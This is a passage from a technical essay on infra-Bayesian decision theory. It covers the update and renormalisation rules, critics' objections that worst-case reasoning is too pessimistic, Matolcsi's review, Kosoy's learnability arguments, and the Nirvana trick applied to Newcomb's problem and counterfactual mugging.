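Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out the update for finite problems. Let L be the observed event and g the payoffs that the plan would have brought otherwise. The *raw update* replaces each pair by

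(m restricted to L, b + the part of m(g) that comes from outside L).

The total of m is multiplied by the probability m assigned to L. This preserves information about how well each prior predicted the observation, which is lost when each prior is updated separately.

*Renormalisation* then puts the values back on a scale from 0 to 1. It subtracts the lowest value of a constant payoff of 0 from every b, and divides both parts of every pair by the gap between the lowest values of constant payoffs of 1 and 0. In the coin game those two values are 0.75 and 0.25 after heads, so one subtracts 0.25 and divides by 0.5:

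| Scheme | Before the toss (total, b) | Raw update | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| REVERSE HEADS | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.25) | (1, 0) |

Saying "heads" is now worth 1.5 under COPY and 0 under REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 1. The worst case is 0 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so you say "tails".

With a single prior, the subtraction removes b and the division is by the probability of L, so the result is Bayes's rule. Renormalisation fails if the gap is zero, which means that nothing you do from then on can improve the worst case. This failure corresponds to a Bayesian conditioning on an event of probability zero. Aryal and colleagues also note that the raw update is linear, so a program only has to track the corners of the set.

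A learner with a prior over several infradistributions updates by multiplying the weight of each by its gap. For a single distribution, the gap is the probability of L, as in Bayes's theorem. For a set, it also depends on what the plan would have earned without the observation. If one member of the set gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, the gap is 0.01 if the plan would have earned 0 without the observation, and 0.5 if it would have earned 1. The gap measures how much is at stake in the branch the learner is in, which isn't quite the same as how likely that branch was.

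### The same object as a function

One can also describe an infradistribution without listing any pairs. Write h(f) for its lowest value on f. Then h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, h never falls when payoffs rise, and h is concave and uniformly continuous. Kosoy and Appel proved the converse as well: every function with these properties comes from an infradistribution, and from only one if the set includes all the pairs that could be added without changing a minimum. An ordinary probability distribution is the case in which h is linear. The updated value of f is

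[h(f on L, g elsewhere) − h(0 on L, g elsewhere)] / [h(1 on L, g elsewhere) − h(0 on L, g elsewhere)].

Gilboa and Schmeidler's function I, from the proof of their 1989 theorem, was also monotone and concave, but it had to double when all the payoffs doubled, whereas the updated h need not. After heads, an act that pays x under COPY and y under REVERSE HEADS has a value equal to the lower of x + 0.5 and y. Payoffs of 0 and 0.5 give a value of 0.5, and doubling them to 0 and 1 still gives 0.5. The updated preferences therefore violate certainty-independence, and no set of ordinary priors can represent them.

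Economists already had a name for preferences like these. Gilboa and Marinacci describe the *variational preferences* that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini axiomatised in 2006, which rank acts by

min over P of ( E_P[u(f)] + c(P) ).

One reading of c(P) is the cost to an adversary of choosing the prior P. After heads, COPY costs Murphy 0.5, because he would have had to pay out more if the coin had landed tails. (In general, infradistributions go further, since the totals of m can also differ.)

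### How new the update is

The denominator and the subtracted term are the same for every act, so the ranking depends only on the value of f with g filled in wherever L doesn't happen. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 construction with a different filling. Kosoy and Appel don't make this comparison where they introduce the update; it is an inference from the two formulas.

The choice of which payoffs to fill in matters a great deal. If you fill in the best prize in the coin game, "heads" and "tails" both have a worst case of 0.5, and you are indifferent again. Filling in the plan's own payoffs breaks the tie. Hanany and Klibanoff describe a closer precedent, a rule that Mark Machina and David Schmeidler used in 1992, which fills in the payoffs of the act originally chosen. They also proved that if the updated preferences must follow MEU, no update can preserve the ranking of all the available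 acts that share the plan's payoffs off the event. This result does not apply to infra-Bayesianism, because its updated preferences need not follow MEU. So infra-Bayesianism mainly adds to the older rules a form for beliefs that can be updated this way repeatedly, and a way to combine them with a prior over hypotheses.

Kosoy and Appel also proved a counterpart of Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, a decision rule that no other rule dominates is optimal for some infradistribution. This adds little where Wald's theorem holds, since a single prior is already an infradistribution, but infradistributions can justify some rules more naturally. For example, a Bayesian needs a different prior for each number of trials to justify the minimax estimate of a success rate, while the set of all distributions over success rates justifies it for any number of trials. The theorem doesn't imply that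 one infradistribution will work across problems in general.

### Deciding by what did not happen

Consistency has a price, which is that payoffs in branches you know to be closed can decide what you do. Suppose a warning light comes on in a machine. Theory A gave this a probability of 0.5 and theory B gave it 0.01. There are two possible repairs:

| Repair | Payoff if A is true | Payoff if B is true |
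|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If the machine would have earned 1 with the light off, the lowest value before renormalisation is 0.95 for the first repair and 0.65 for the second, so you would choose the first. If it would have earned 0, the lowest values are 0.004 and 0.005, so you would choose the second. Theory B then determines the choice, although the light was 50 times as likely under theory A. Compared with the first repair, the second gains 0.001 under B and loses 0.3 under A, both measured from before the light came on. Updating each theory separately would have favoured the first repair in both cases.

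This result is strange, but someone planning by maximin before the light came on would have chosen the same repair, and the update only preserves that choice. A learner can avoid the problem by treating A and B as separate hypotheses and giving each a weight. With equal weights, it would choose the first repair whatever the machine earned with the light off.

Readers of the 2020 posts questioned whether the past plan should have this authority. One described a case in which you walk into an empty room and learn only what COPY and REVERSE HEADS pay after heads. You are indifferent, so you say "heads". Then a voice tells you that a fair coin had landed heads, and what each scheme would have paid after tails. The reader asked whether you should change your answer, given that the choice in front of you has not changed.

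The reply compared this with *counterfactual mugging*, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. It asks you for $10 after tails, and gives you $100 after heads if it predicted that you would pay after tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $45 on average, so someone who would pay has a similar reason to switch to "tails" in the empty room. (Infra-Bayesians represent such predictors with the Nirvana trick.) The comparison won't persuade anyone who thinks paying is a mistake.

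Kosoy answered that one could also ask a Bayesian why, if priors are subjective, Bayes's rule should relate today's beliefs to yesterday's. She argued that guarantees for a learning algorithm are stated relative to the prior, so an algorithm built to meet them should stay consistent with that prior. She also accepted that a past self can have reason to trust a later self's judgement over its own, for instance when the later self has learned from running computations. This is a good answer for someone designing a learner, but it gives less guidance to a person who has just seen heads and no longer cares about tails.

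Another reader thought that full consistency demands too much of agents with limited abilities and describes people poorly, since they are often inconsistent. The strongest arguments for consistency involve a series of bets that leaves an inconsistent person worse off. These arguments work only if the person returns to much the same situation, which may never happen after a fundamental change in how they see the world. Kosoy saw no reason to weaken a requirement the theory already meets, but expected practical algorithms to use simplified updates.

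The constant b also makes beliefs depend on values again. Before any observation, a set of priors can simply represent the claim that the true distribution is in the set. After an update, the pairs depend on the utility function and the plan, so two people with the same hypotheses and evidence can hold different infradistributions because they wanted different things. One commenter asked what feature of reality could make such a set correct. Kosoy replied that an ordinary set guarantees one minimum payoff if the true distribution is inside it and nothing otherwise, while a general infradistribution guarantees a minimum that varies with the true distribution. This reply gives the updated set a clear meaning as a guarantee about payoffs, but not as a description of the world.

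## The pessimism objection to infra-Bayesianism, 2020 onwards

Infra-Bayesians took their sets of distributions from imprecise probability, a theory that mostly decision theorists and economists had used before, as Kosoy said in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Critics had already called imprecise probability pessimistic, and readers made the same objection to infra-Bayesianism in the comments on Kosoy and Appel's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), with their own examples.

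### Strokes, meteors and wasted energy

One critic wrote that the worst case is dying of a stroke in the next few seconds, and that this is no basis for choosing a policy. Another imagined a gambler choosing between slot machines while a meteor might be about to come through the ceiling. Little is worth doing if the meteor is coming, so a gambler who assumes the worst will spend a lot of time saying goodbye. Similarly, a physicist who finds an unexplained particle might have to assume that it will destroy the laboratory, since no known law rules this out.

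A third critic focused on the rules that bind Murphy. If the only rule is that the world must be a legal chess position, Murphy can answer any move with checkmate, so your move makes no difference. Your actions seem to limit him only if they use up something he needs. Suppose that anyone who flips a bit must also change one of four special bits from 1 to 0. Each flip you make then leaves Murphy one fewer flip. Maximin therefore seems to give you a reason to destroy resources to keep them from Murphy. The critic later imagined a hidden superintelligence that could turn all the usable energy nearby into a hellscape, in which case the best defence would be to burn the energy first.

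### Averages inside and outside the minimum

Murphy minimises a policy's expected payoff, not its payoff in the worst outcome. Suppose a hypothesis allows the chance of a stroke in the next minute to be anything up to one in a million, and a policy is worth 0.8 without a stroke and 0 with one. Murphy chooses the highest chance allowed, so the policy's value is 0.8 × 0.999999 = 0.7999992, even though its worst outcome is worth 0.

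The learner also averages over its hypotheses. Kosoy replied to the first critic that one of these hypotheses can put an upper limit on the risk of a stroke, and that the learner would come to rely on that hypothesis and plan accordingly.

The critic also pointed out, correctly, that if the truth lies outside all the learner's hypotheses, the learner hasn't found the worst case either. Kosoy replied that the world needs only to have some simple properties that the learner can exploit. This assumption is weaker than a Bayesian's, but the guarantees still depend on it.

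### Hypotheses that drop out

Write V(π) for the value of policy π, which is the average of its values Vᵢ(π) under the separate hypotheses, with weights wᵢ. Suppose hypothesis 0 dooms every policy equally, so that V₀ is the same number c for all of them. For any two policies π and ρ,

V(π) − V(ρ) = w₀(c − c) + w₁[V₁(π) − V₁(ρ)] + w₂[V₂(π) − V₂(ρ)] + …

The first term is zero, so the learner ranks policies as if it had never considered hypothesis 0, unless that hypothesis has all the weight. This is true for any value of c, so a meteor that brought everlasting bliss whatever anyone did wouldn't affect the ranking either.

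Suppose the gambler gives a weight of 0.95 to a normal game, in which two machines pay 0.6 and 0.5 on average, and 0.05 to a meteor that makes both worthless. Their expected payoffs are then 0.57 and 0.475. With the weights reversed, the expected payoffs are 0.03 and 0.025, so the first machine is still better.

Goodbyes don't drop out so easily, because they are worth something even if the meteor comes. If they are worth 0.05 either way, the gambler should still play, at 0.57 against 0.05, unless the weight on a normal game falls below 1/12. But a quick call to the gambler's parents might cost only 0.001 of the winnings in a normal game and be worth 0.05 if the meteor comes. Calling and then playing has a value of

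0.95 × 0.599 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.572,

slightly more than playing without the call. That seems a sensible amount of attention to pay to a meteor.

All this assumes that the gambler gives the meteor a weight. If the normal game and the meteor are two possibilities within a single hypothesis, playing has a value of 0 and saying goodbye has a value of 0.05. The defender who gave the cancellation argument conceded that the critic would be right in that case.

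### What evidence can rule out

Matolcsi's *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* (2023) describes a learner that guesses the bits of a sequence and is sometimes right. If Murphy were free to choose every bit, the learner would always be wrong, so it can rule that hypothesis out.

The infra-Bayesian update gives the same result, because it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the gap between its lowest expected payoff when the payoff is fixed at 1 from then on and its lowest when the payoff is fixed at 0. Suppose the payoff is the share of correct guesses, and the first guess was right. Under the hypothesis that Murphy can do anything, he could have made the first guess and all later ones wrong, for a payoff of 0. Both lowest values are therefore 0, so the gap is 0 and the hypothesis loses all its weight. Under the hypothesis that the bits are fair coin tosses,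 the gap is 1/2.

The physicist can reason in the same way. If the particle has already passed through the detector and the laboratory is still standing, Murphy can't have been free to use it as he liked. But another hypothesis might be that the particle is harmless until next Tuesday and could do anything after that. No observation so far counts against this hypothesis, so it will influence the physicist's plans unless it has a low weight or makes every plan equally bad. (A Bayesian also needs a prior to dismiss such hypotheses.) Matolcsi adds that Murphy plans for the long run, so a learner who has seen a pattern hold should remember that it may be part of a trick.

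Evidence also helps only if some hypothesis connects the future with the past. If Murphy must choose a coin's bias once, before the first toss, Laplace's rule of succession soon forecasts the tosses nearly as well as someone who knows the bias. But if he can choose a new bias for every toss, no learning method can use the earlier tosses to predict the next one.

In Kosoy's summary, infra-Bayesians assume the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable". She compared this to assuming the worst situation consistent with a logical theory, which still lets you collect every gain you can prove.

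"Unknowable" has to cover a good deal here, including things about which people have a reasonable hunch. One reader imagined suspecting that another agent, who chooses the odd bits of a sequence, slightly prefers 1. Suppose you give a weight of 0.3 to the hypothesis that every odd bit has at least a 60 per cent chance of being 1, and 0.7 to the hypothesis that the odd bits could be anything. An even-money bet of 1 on a single odd bit has a value of

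0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.64,

so you decline. A Bayesian who treated the bits as fair coin tosses if the hunch was wrong would expect to gain 0.06, and would accept.

The reply to this reader was to bet occasionally and stop after losing too much. With 1,000 odd-numbered bits, you could bet on each until you were 5 down. You would lose 5 if Murphy controls the bits and gain more than 170 on average if the hunch is right, so this strategy's value is at least 0.3 × 170 − 0.7 × 5 = 47.5. The hunch is therefore very useful if you can risk some losses to test it, but almost useless for a single bet.

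### Burning the energy

The first answer to the critic who wanted to destroy resources was that Murphy is only a nickname for the minimum, not an actual enemy who could run out of supplies. Spending resources to protect yourself against the worst possibilities is ordinary risk aversion. This answer deals with the first version of the example, but a hidden superintelligence would be an actual enemy, and a learner could have a hypothesis about one. The defenders therefore worked out when burning energy would pay. With some numbers filled in, the choice looks like this:

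| Policy | Normal world | Hostile world |
|---|---|---|
| Act normally | 1 | 0 |
| Burn the energy | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the normal world has weight p, acting normally is worth p and burning energy is worth 0.3, so burning is better only when p is below 0.3. A more flexible plan is to act normally and start burning energy if things begin to go wrong. If that plan earned 1 in the normal world and 0.2 in the hostile one, it would be worth 0.92 when p is 0.9, compared with 0.9 for acting normally and 0.3 for burning energy from the start.

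The critic wondered whether this was really *Pascal's mugging*, a puzzle in which a very unlikely threat or promise is so large that it outweighs everything else. The size of the disaster alone does not make it outweigh everything else. If the hostile world were worth −1,000,000 when you act normally and −999,999 when you burn the energy, burning it would gain you only 1 there, and you would act normally for any p above about 0.59.

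The problem arises when burning the energy makes an enormous difference to the hostile payoff. If burning raised that payoff from −1,000,000 to −500,000, you would burn the energy unless p was above 0.9999986. But a Bayesian with the same probabilities and payoffs would do the same, so taking the minimum does not cause the problem.

The minimum does matter when the two worlds have no weights. Under full Knightian uncertainty between them, the lowest value is 0 for acting normally and 0.3 for burning, so the agent chooses burning. It would do so even if acting normally earned a million in the normal world.

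### Which uncertainties get probabilities

The defence against the charge of pessimism therefore depends on which uncertainties the learner gives probabilities to. Both versions of the energy example have the same worlds and payoffs, but the learner acts normally if the worlds are two hypotheses with suitable weights, and burns the energy if they are two possibilities within one hypothesis.

Savage's ladder works the same way. With a test that is right 95 per cent of the time, following the test is worth 0.9 if the ladder is sound and −1.45 if it is defective, while throwing the ladder away is always worth −1. If a single hypothesis covers both cases, the owner therefore ignores the test, as under maximin. If "sound" and "defective" are separate hypotheses with equal weights, following the test is worth −0.275 and is the best plan. It beats throwing the ladder away as long as "sound" has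 a weight above about 0.19.

Averaging across hypotheses resolves all three complaints from the 1950s, because an unlikely hypothesis has limited influence, evidence changes the weights, and the value under every hypothesis counts. The complaints still mostly apply within a hypothesis. One far-fetched distribution can determine the choice, and a higher payoff under any of the others makes no difference. Updating on evidence can change what the distributions imply, but it doesn't give the learner odds on which of them is true.

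Kosoy's word "unknowable" suggests giving weights to the uncertainties the learner could resolve and leaving the rest to Murphy. But which uncertainties a learner can resolve depends on its hypotheses, which the designer chooses.

A designer who is unsure can include both kinds. In the energy example, one hypothesis could describe the normal world, with weight w, and another could allow either world, with weight 1 − w. Acting normally is then worth w and burning is worth 0.3, so the choice again flips at w = 0.3. The designer no longer has to decide between weights and a worst case, but still has to choose w. Instead of deciding which priors belong in the set, the designer now decides which hypotheses to include and how much weight to give them.

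### Worlds worse than disorder

In 2023 Roger Dearnaley, whose background is in theoretical physics, asked whether infra-Bayesianism could be used for *value learning*, in which an AI has to find out what people want. He expected a mix of good and bad luck from things outside his control, not the worst possible outcome every time.

Dearnaley thought of Murphy as a stand-in for entropy, the tendency towards disorder, which is usually bad for people. But some situations are worse than disorder. Someone who scores below 20 per cent on a quiz with five options per question has done worse than random guessing, and a minefield left over from a war can be worse than a wasteland. In a sufficiently bad world, disrupting things would be a fairly good strategy, so Murphy, who never improves matters, is a poor model of disorder there.

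The objection is right that the two are different, but a learner can still use disorder if it has a hypothesis about it. If it knows that a die is fair and independent of the answer key, it can use the die to choose its answers and expect to score 20 per cent, whatever the key is. Similarly, if it knows that a harmful machine leaves the world at a value of 0.1 and that wrecking the machine would leave it at 0.25 or more, it will wreck the machine. But if its hypotheses leave the effects of wrecking open, Murphy can choose the worst ones, and the learner will leave the machine running. This is a real drawback of the rule, because people often have good reason to expect that breaking something harmful will help, even if they can't say exactly what will happen.

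Dearnaley also asked whether such an AI would see any point in studying human values if it assumed that the answer would always be the worst one. It can have a reason to study them. Suppose people want either A or B, and the AI gets 1 for providing the right one and 0 for the wrong one. Asking first and then providing what they want is worth 0.9 in both cases. Without any weights, the AI compares the lowest values, which are 0.9 for asking and 0 for providing A or B straight away, so it asks. But asking is pointless if a hypothesis allows Murphy to choose people's answers independently of what they want.

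Another participant in the discussion objected instead that an agent assuming the worst may need strange-looking utilities to behave well, which would make it hard for people to check whether it had learned their values correctly. Dearnaley answered that the AI should learn people's preferences between gambles, which would leave little room for strange utilities. His answer works for an agent that maximises expected utility, but it doesn't fully resolve the problem for infra-Bayesians, because the same utilities can lead to different choices when the agent also takes a minimum.

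### Matolcsi's critical review

Matolcsi spent about three months studying infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy as his mentor, and published a mostly critical review in February 2023. He thought the theory improved on classical learning theory, but that it was unclear by how much. His companion article, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, calls the general guarantees so far "pretty weak".

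One example in his later explanation shows how weak they can be. Suppose every fourth bit of a sequence is 0, and a learner has low regret under the hypothesis that this is so and that the other bits could be anything. In the long run the learner will get at least about a quarter of the bits right, since that is what it could achieve against Murphy by always guessing 0 on every fourth bit. This is less than the half that someone would expect from guessing with a fair coin. (Murphy controls the learner's coins too, unless a hypothesis says otherwise.)

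The guarantee that a quarter of the guesses will be correct doesn't require the learner to get every fourth bit right. On the square-free sequence, a learner that always guesses 1 gets most of the bits right but every fourth one wrong. Matolcsi would have liked a proof that the learner picks up this obvious pattern. Kosoy answered that a wrong guess on one bit might make others easier to guess, and that the learner's overall success is what counts. That is a fair defence of the goal, but the learner is still guaranteed no more than it could secure in a hostile world.

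Someone in a reading group asked Matolcsi whether such a "maximally paranoid" method wouldn't do worse than a Bayesian one in ordinary conditions. He agreed that it was unnecessarily paranoid. He expected Kosoy to reply that a full Bayesian treatment isn't available, but he suspected that infra-Bayesian hypotheses would have to be impractically detailed too before an agent could do well with them. (An experiment has since measured the cost of this caution in a simple setting.)

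This pessimism also doesn't protect an agent from irreversible mistakes. Matolcsi describes two environments in which the first move decides everything. In one, action A leads to heaven and action B leads to hell, and in the other the outcomes are swapped. No policy can do well in both, and assuming the worst doesn't help because both actions have the same worst case. Kosoy has said that avoiding such traps is a largely separate problem.

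In the review, Matolcsi also doubted that any theory of ideal agents would help with real ones. He expected the first dangerous AIs to be about as capable as Napoleon and the bomb designer Edward Teller combined, and able to copy themselves. He granted that Napoleon might have been slightly closer to an infra-Bayesian than to a Bayesian, since people prepare for the worst, but he didn't think knowing this would have helped the British generals predict Napoleon's movements. Kosoy hopes that people can either build AI on principles they understand or learn in what sense existing systems approximate an ideal agent. Matolcsi thought both were unlikely in time.

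His most serious objection was to *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy's extension of the theory to agents that value the computations taking place in the universe. In the extension's original form, an agent can't give any computation a negative value, which is almost the opposite of excessive pessimism. It would agree to create a hell full of suffering people in exchange for an ice cream, because the ice cream has some value and the suffering counts as zero.

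Kosoy accepted that this was a serious problem. Her best answer at the time was that the available universe is probably finite, so making a hell uses up room that could hold something good. Matolcsi pointed out that the agent might still enslave everyone on Earth if that helped it reach more of the universe and fill it with happy computations later. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, from April 2025, is a later attempt to do without the restriction.

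## Why infra-Bayesians assume the worst case

A learner that averages over its hypotheses could also average within each one, or assume the best case. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, raised this point in his summary of infra-Bayesianism. He saw nothing in the theory that requires the worst-case rule, and he suspected that a best-case rule would give the same results. Caution seemed to him a poor explanation, because human risk aversion is quite different from literal worst-case reasoning and none of the results depended on it. Perhaps many rules would work, in which case one would want to know what they have in common.

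### A floor under the payoff

Kosoy answered that the minimum gives a guarantee. Suppose one slot machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and another pays 1 with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Maximin selects the first machine, and if the ranges are right, the gambler can expect at least 0.4 a round. A best-case rule selects the second machine and values it at 0.9, but the gambler's true average could be as low as 0.1.

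Taking the middle of each range gives both machines a value of 0.5 and doesn't guarantee a minimum either. Kosoy explained on AXRP that any averaging over the set turns the learner back into a Bayesian, whose guarantees generally hold only if the prior covers what happens. Suppose a Bayesian treats the odd bits of a sequence as fair coin tosses, when two thirds of them are 0. That mistake can stop the Bayesian from learning a real pattern in the even bits.

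A learner with several hypotheses needs one more step. Write Vᵢ(π) for the lowest expected payoff of policy π under hypothesis i, and Vᵢ* for the highest such value that any policy achieves. A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if, as the learner cares more about the distant future, a single policy can bring Vᵢ(π) as close as we like to Vᵢ* for every hypothesis in the class. If the true environment satisfies hypothesis i, then

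true expected payoff ≥ Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ* − ε,

where ε shrinks to zero as the learner becomes more patient. The first inequality holds because the true environment is one of those that Murphy could have chosen. The second is learnability. So a patient learner earns at least about as much as it could have secured by knowing from the start that hypothesis i was true. Under a best-case rule the first inequality points the other way, and Shah accepted this part of the answer.

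The guarantee requires a learnable class of hypotheses that includes a true one. Learnability excludes traps like the choice between heaven and hell in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. The guarantee also applies only in the limit, though Appel and Kosoy have since bounded the regret at finite times, in work Kosoy announced in *New paper infra-Bayesian decision estimation theory*.

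### Other aims in the form of a minimum

Kosoy also told Shah about an unpublished theorem that one can write virtually any guarantee in infra-Bayesian form. A designer lists increasingly strict demands, each specifying how much the policy must earn in every environment, and wants a policy that meets the strictest demand possible. Under mild conditions, that policy is optimal for some infra-Bayesian hypothesis.

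The choice between acting normally and burning energy shows how this can work. Acting normally pays 1 in the normal world and 0 in the hostile one, while burning the energy pays 0.3 in both. Suppose the designer demands at least v in the normal world but only v − 0.5 in the hostile one. The highest v that a policy can meet is the lower of

(payoff in the normal world) and (payoff in the hostile world + 0.5).

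The minimum over the two affine measures, which have constants of 0 and 0.5, is 0.5 for acting normally and 0.3 for burning, so the learner acts normally. The constant of 0.5 is how much less the designer demands of the hostile world.

Kosoy pointed out that minimax regret also reduces to maximin if the hypotheses may depend on the utility function. The farmer's crops show one way to do this. Crop A pays 0 in a dry year and 10 in a wet one, and crop B pays 6 and 3, so the best available payoffs are 6 and 10. Adding 4 to every dry-year payoff makes both of these 10. A is now (4, 10) and B is (10, 3), so maximin selects A, just as minimax regret did. If crop C, at (10, 0), is also for sale, the best dry-year payoff is already 10, so nothing is added and maximin selects B. The amount added comes from the list of crops rather than from any fact about the weather, which is why making C available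 can change the choice even though the farmer doesn't choose C.

Kosoy doesn't recommend minimax regret for learning. In a comment on Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, she called adversarial bandits the closest thing to learning with minimax regret, but she thinks even that method implicitly assumes the adversary doesn't react to the learner. She considers regret against an adversary statistically intractable in Markov decision processes, where each action also affects which state comes next.

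These reductions show that a designer can express many demands as a worst-case minimum. Those demands were guarantees to begin with, so the reductions won't persuade someone who doubts that guarantees are the right aim.

### Rules that allow learning

Kosoy tried a different argument in notes posted online. She considered every continuous rule for scoring a set of distributions and asked which ones keep natural classes of hypotheses learnable when the rule's score replaces the minimum. Maximin passes for finite environments in which the learner can get from any state to any other. So does Hurwicz's rule, which puts any fixed weight on the lowest expected payoff and the rest on the highest. Kosoy calls this *mesomism* because it lies between pessimism and optimism. Rules that never give a larger set a lower score also seem to pass, but they treat nature as a helper, and she finds them uninteresting.

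Some sums of rules fail. One such sum adds the lowest expected value of one reward to the lowest expected value of another, so each reward gets its own worst case, even if the two worst cases can't happen together. Adding a worst-case rule to one that treats nature as a helper can also destroy learnability. Mesomism is a sum of this second kind, so it seems to matter that both its parts use the same reward.

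Kosoy left open whether any other rules are learnable. If some are, infra-Bayesianism has interesting generalisations. If none are, maximin has a new kind of justification, since as far as she knew, no axiomatic theory like Savage's had used learnability as a criterion.

The problem still appears to be open. harfe, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, gave a counterexample to a different conjecture of hers, about when an option can be the only best one for someone who uses maximin. In the counterexample, the options are the ranges of probability from 0 to x, for every x up to 1. The full range meets the conjecture's condition, but it can't be the only best option, because it contains all the other ranges and a minimum over a larger set is never higher. The counterexample doesn't bear on which rules are learnable.

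Even if Kosoy's list of learnable rules is complete, it doesn't determine w. With w at 1/4, the gambler values the first machine at 0.55 and the second at 0.7, and so plays the second. The floor then falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

Kosoy's reply of sorts is that one can rewrite the weighted rule as maximin over a smaller set. One starts with the distribution most favourable to the rule's choice, which here gives 0.9 for the second machine and, say, 0.6 for the first, and moves every distribution in the set three quarters of the way towards it. The ranges shrink to 0.55–0.6 for the first machine and 0.7–0.9 for the second, so maximin now selects the second machine, as the weighted rule does. This works in general because no act's minimum over the new set exceeds its weighted score, and the chosen act's minimum equals its weighted score.

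But one can build the set only after working out what the weighted rule chooses. Like the priors in Wald's complete class theorem, the set describes a choice without explaining it. Kosoy offered the reduction to people who already accept Hurwicz's rule, not as a reason to accept the rule. Of the arguments so far, only the guarantee is a reason to put all the weight on the lowest value.

### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

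Shah was right that some of the theory's results don't need pessimism. In *Newcomb's problem*, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted you would take that box alone.

The environments in an infra-Bayesian hypothesis react to actions, but here the contents of the box depend on your policy. Kosoy and Appel get round this with the *Nirvana trick*. They include a separate environment for each policy the predictor might expect, and they add a rule that anyone who acts against the prediction goes to Nirvana and receives an infinite reward. Murphy wants your payoff to be low, so he never chooses an environment in which the prediction would turn out wrong:

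| Policy | Predicted: opaque box only | Predicted: both boxes | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under maximin, you therefore take only the opaque box. Without the trick, the Nirvana cells would contain $0 and $1,001,000, and you would take both boxes.

Shah suggested the reverse, in which you assume the best case and a wrong prediction sends you to hell, with a reward of minus infinity. The highest values in the two rows are then $1,000,000 and $1,000, so you make the same choice. Kosoy agreed that this works. But Appel warned against combining hell with the worst-case assumption, because Murphy would then always mispredict you. Every policy would be worth minus infinity, so you would have no reason to prefer any of them.

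One reader thought the trick was a disguised way of giving wrong predictions zero probability, which *evidential decision theory* could do by treating your act as evidence of what the predictor did. Infra-Bayesianism and evidential decision theory agree on Newcomb's problem but not on counterfactual mugging, where the predictor asks you for $10 after a coin lands tails. Murphy again has to predict correctly, because you could expose a mistake after tails, so an infra-Bayesian pays because doing so gives a better average outcome as judged before the toss. An evidential reasoner who has already seen tails refuses, because the choice is then between losing $10 and losing nothing.

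The trick fails if you can never observe that a prediction was wrong. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects you to leave the small one when you see the large one full. Murphy can choose an environment where the predictor wrongly expects you to take both. The large box is then empty, so you never face the choice that would prove the predictor wrong, and you can get at most $1,000.

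A little noise in the predictor fixes this. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses a version of the trick without infinite rewards, in which payoffs become losses between 0 and 1 and Murphy tries to maximise the expected loss. If you contradict a prediction, the probability of that branch disappears, so the branch adds nothing to the expected loss. Suppose the predictor mistakenly fills the large box 1 per cent of the time when it expects you to take both. If your policy is to leave the small box whenever the large one is full, and take it otherwise, Murphy loses 1 per cent of the remaining probability with each false prediction. The worst average loss he can cause is then about 0.99 in a single round, 0.37 over 100 rounds and 0.04 over 1,000, while it stays at 0.99 for someone who always takes both boxes.

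Gelb states a general theorem for repeated problems that are *pseudocausal*, which roughly means that the result can't depend on what you would do in situations that have no chance of arising. In such problems, policies optimal against Murphy in the long run are also optimal against the actual predictor. Kosoy has noted that, oddly, adding the same constant to every loss can change which policy is optimal. A branch that disappears still counts as zero loss, so Murphy gives up more when a branch disappears after the constant is added.

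### What Murphy stands for

In the Nirvana trick, Murphy is just notation, since an optimist with a hell would work equally well. Appel urged readers to look at the set of distributions instead of picturing Murphy as a real foe. That picture makes it easy to confuse two kinds of hypothesis. If you lose under a hypothesis whatever you do, it doesn't affect your choice. If you lose unless you take an exact sequence of actions, it can determine your choice.

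Shah wanted the set to "reflect reality" and any taste for caution to be kept separate. Appel replied that all risk aversion can be read as being radically uncertain about some part of the world and assuming the worst about it. Mathematically this is right, because every monotone concave way of valuing payoffs corresponds to a set of measures. But it makes Shah's worry more pressing, because if any sufficiently regular form of caution has a corresponding set, the set need not represent anything about the world, as economists had found with their own sets of priors.

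An example of Kosoy's shows the difficulty. Someone has 50 cents and can bet any part of it at even odds on whether a bit will be 0 or 1. With an ordinary set of distributions and utility linear in money, betting either everything or nothing is always optimal. Now take two measures, one that puts a weight of 3 on the bit being 0 and another that puts a weight of 1 on its being 1. Betting x cents on 1 has a value of

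the lower of 3 × (50 − x) and 50 + x,

which is highest at x = 25, where both are 75. This is the kind of small, hedged bet that a cautious person might make. Shah objected that Kosoy seemed to be finding a set to rationalise the behaviour, when the facts should determine the set and the set the behaviour.

Kosoy answered with the idea of a guarantee that varies with the true distribution. She compared a general infradistribution to a fuzzy property, which a distribution can have to some degree, in contrast to an ordinary, or *crisp*, set. In the version with losses, the degree to which a distribution P belongs to the set is the largest number p, up to 1, for which P scaled down by p is still in the set. Murphy could choose that scaled-down measure, so

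p × (expected loss under P) ≤ (worst-case expected loss over the set).

If a policy's worst-case loss is 0.1, its true expected loss is at most 0.1 when the true distribution belongs fully to the set and at most 0.2 when it belongs to degree one half. When the degree is zero, the worst-case loss puts no bound on the true expected loss.

This doesn't fully meet Shah's demand, because the facts alone don't determine how strong the promise should be for each distribution. In the energy example, the designer chose the constant of 0.5 based on how much loss they would tolerate in a hostile world, and no observation of that world could show that value to be wrong.

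## Regret bounds and a first experiment, 2024–2026

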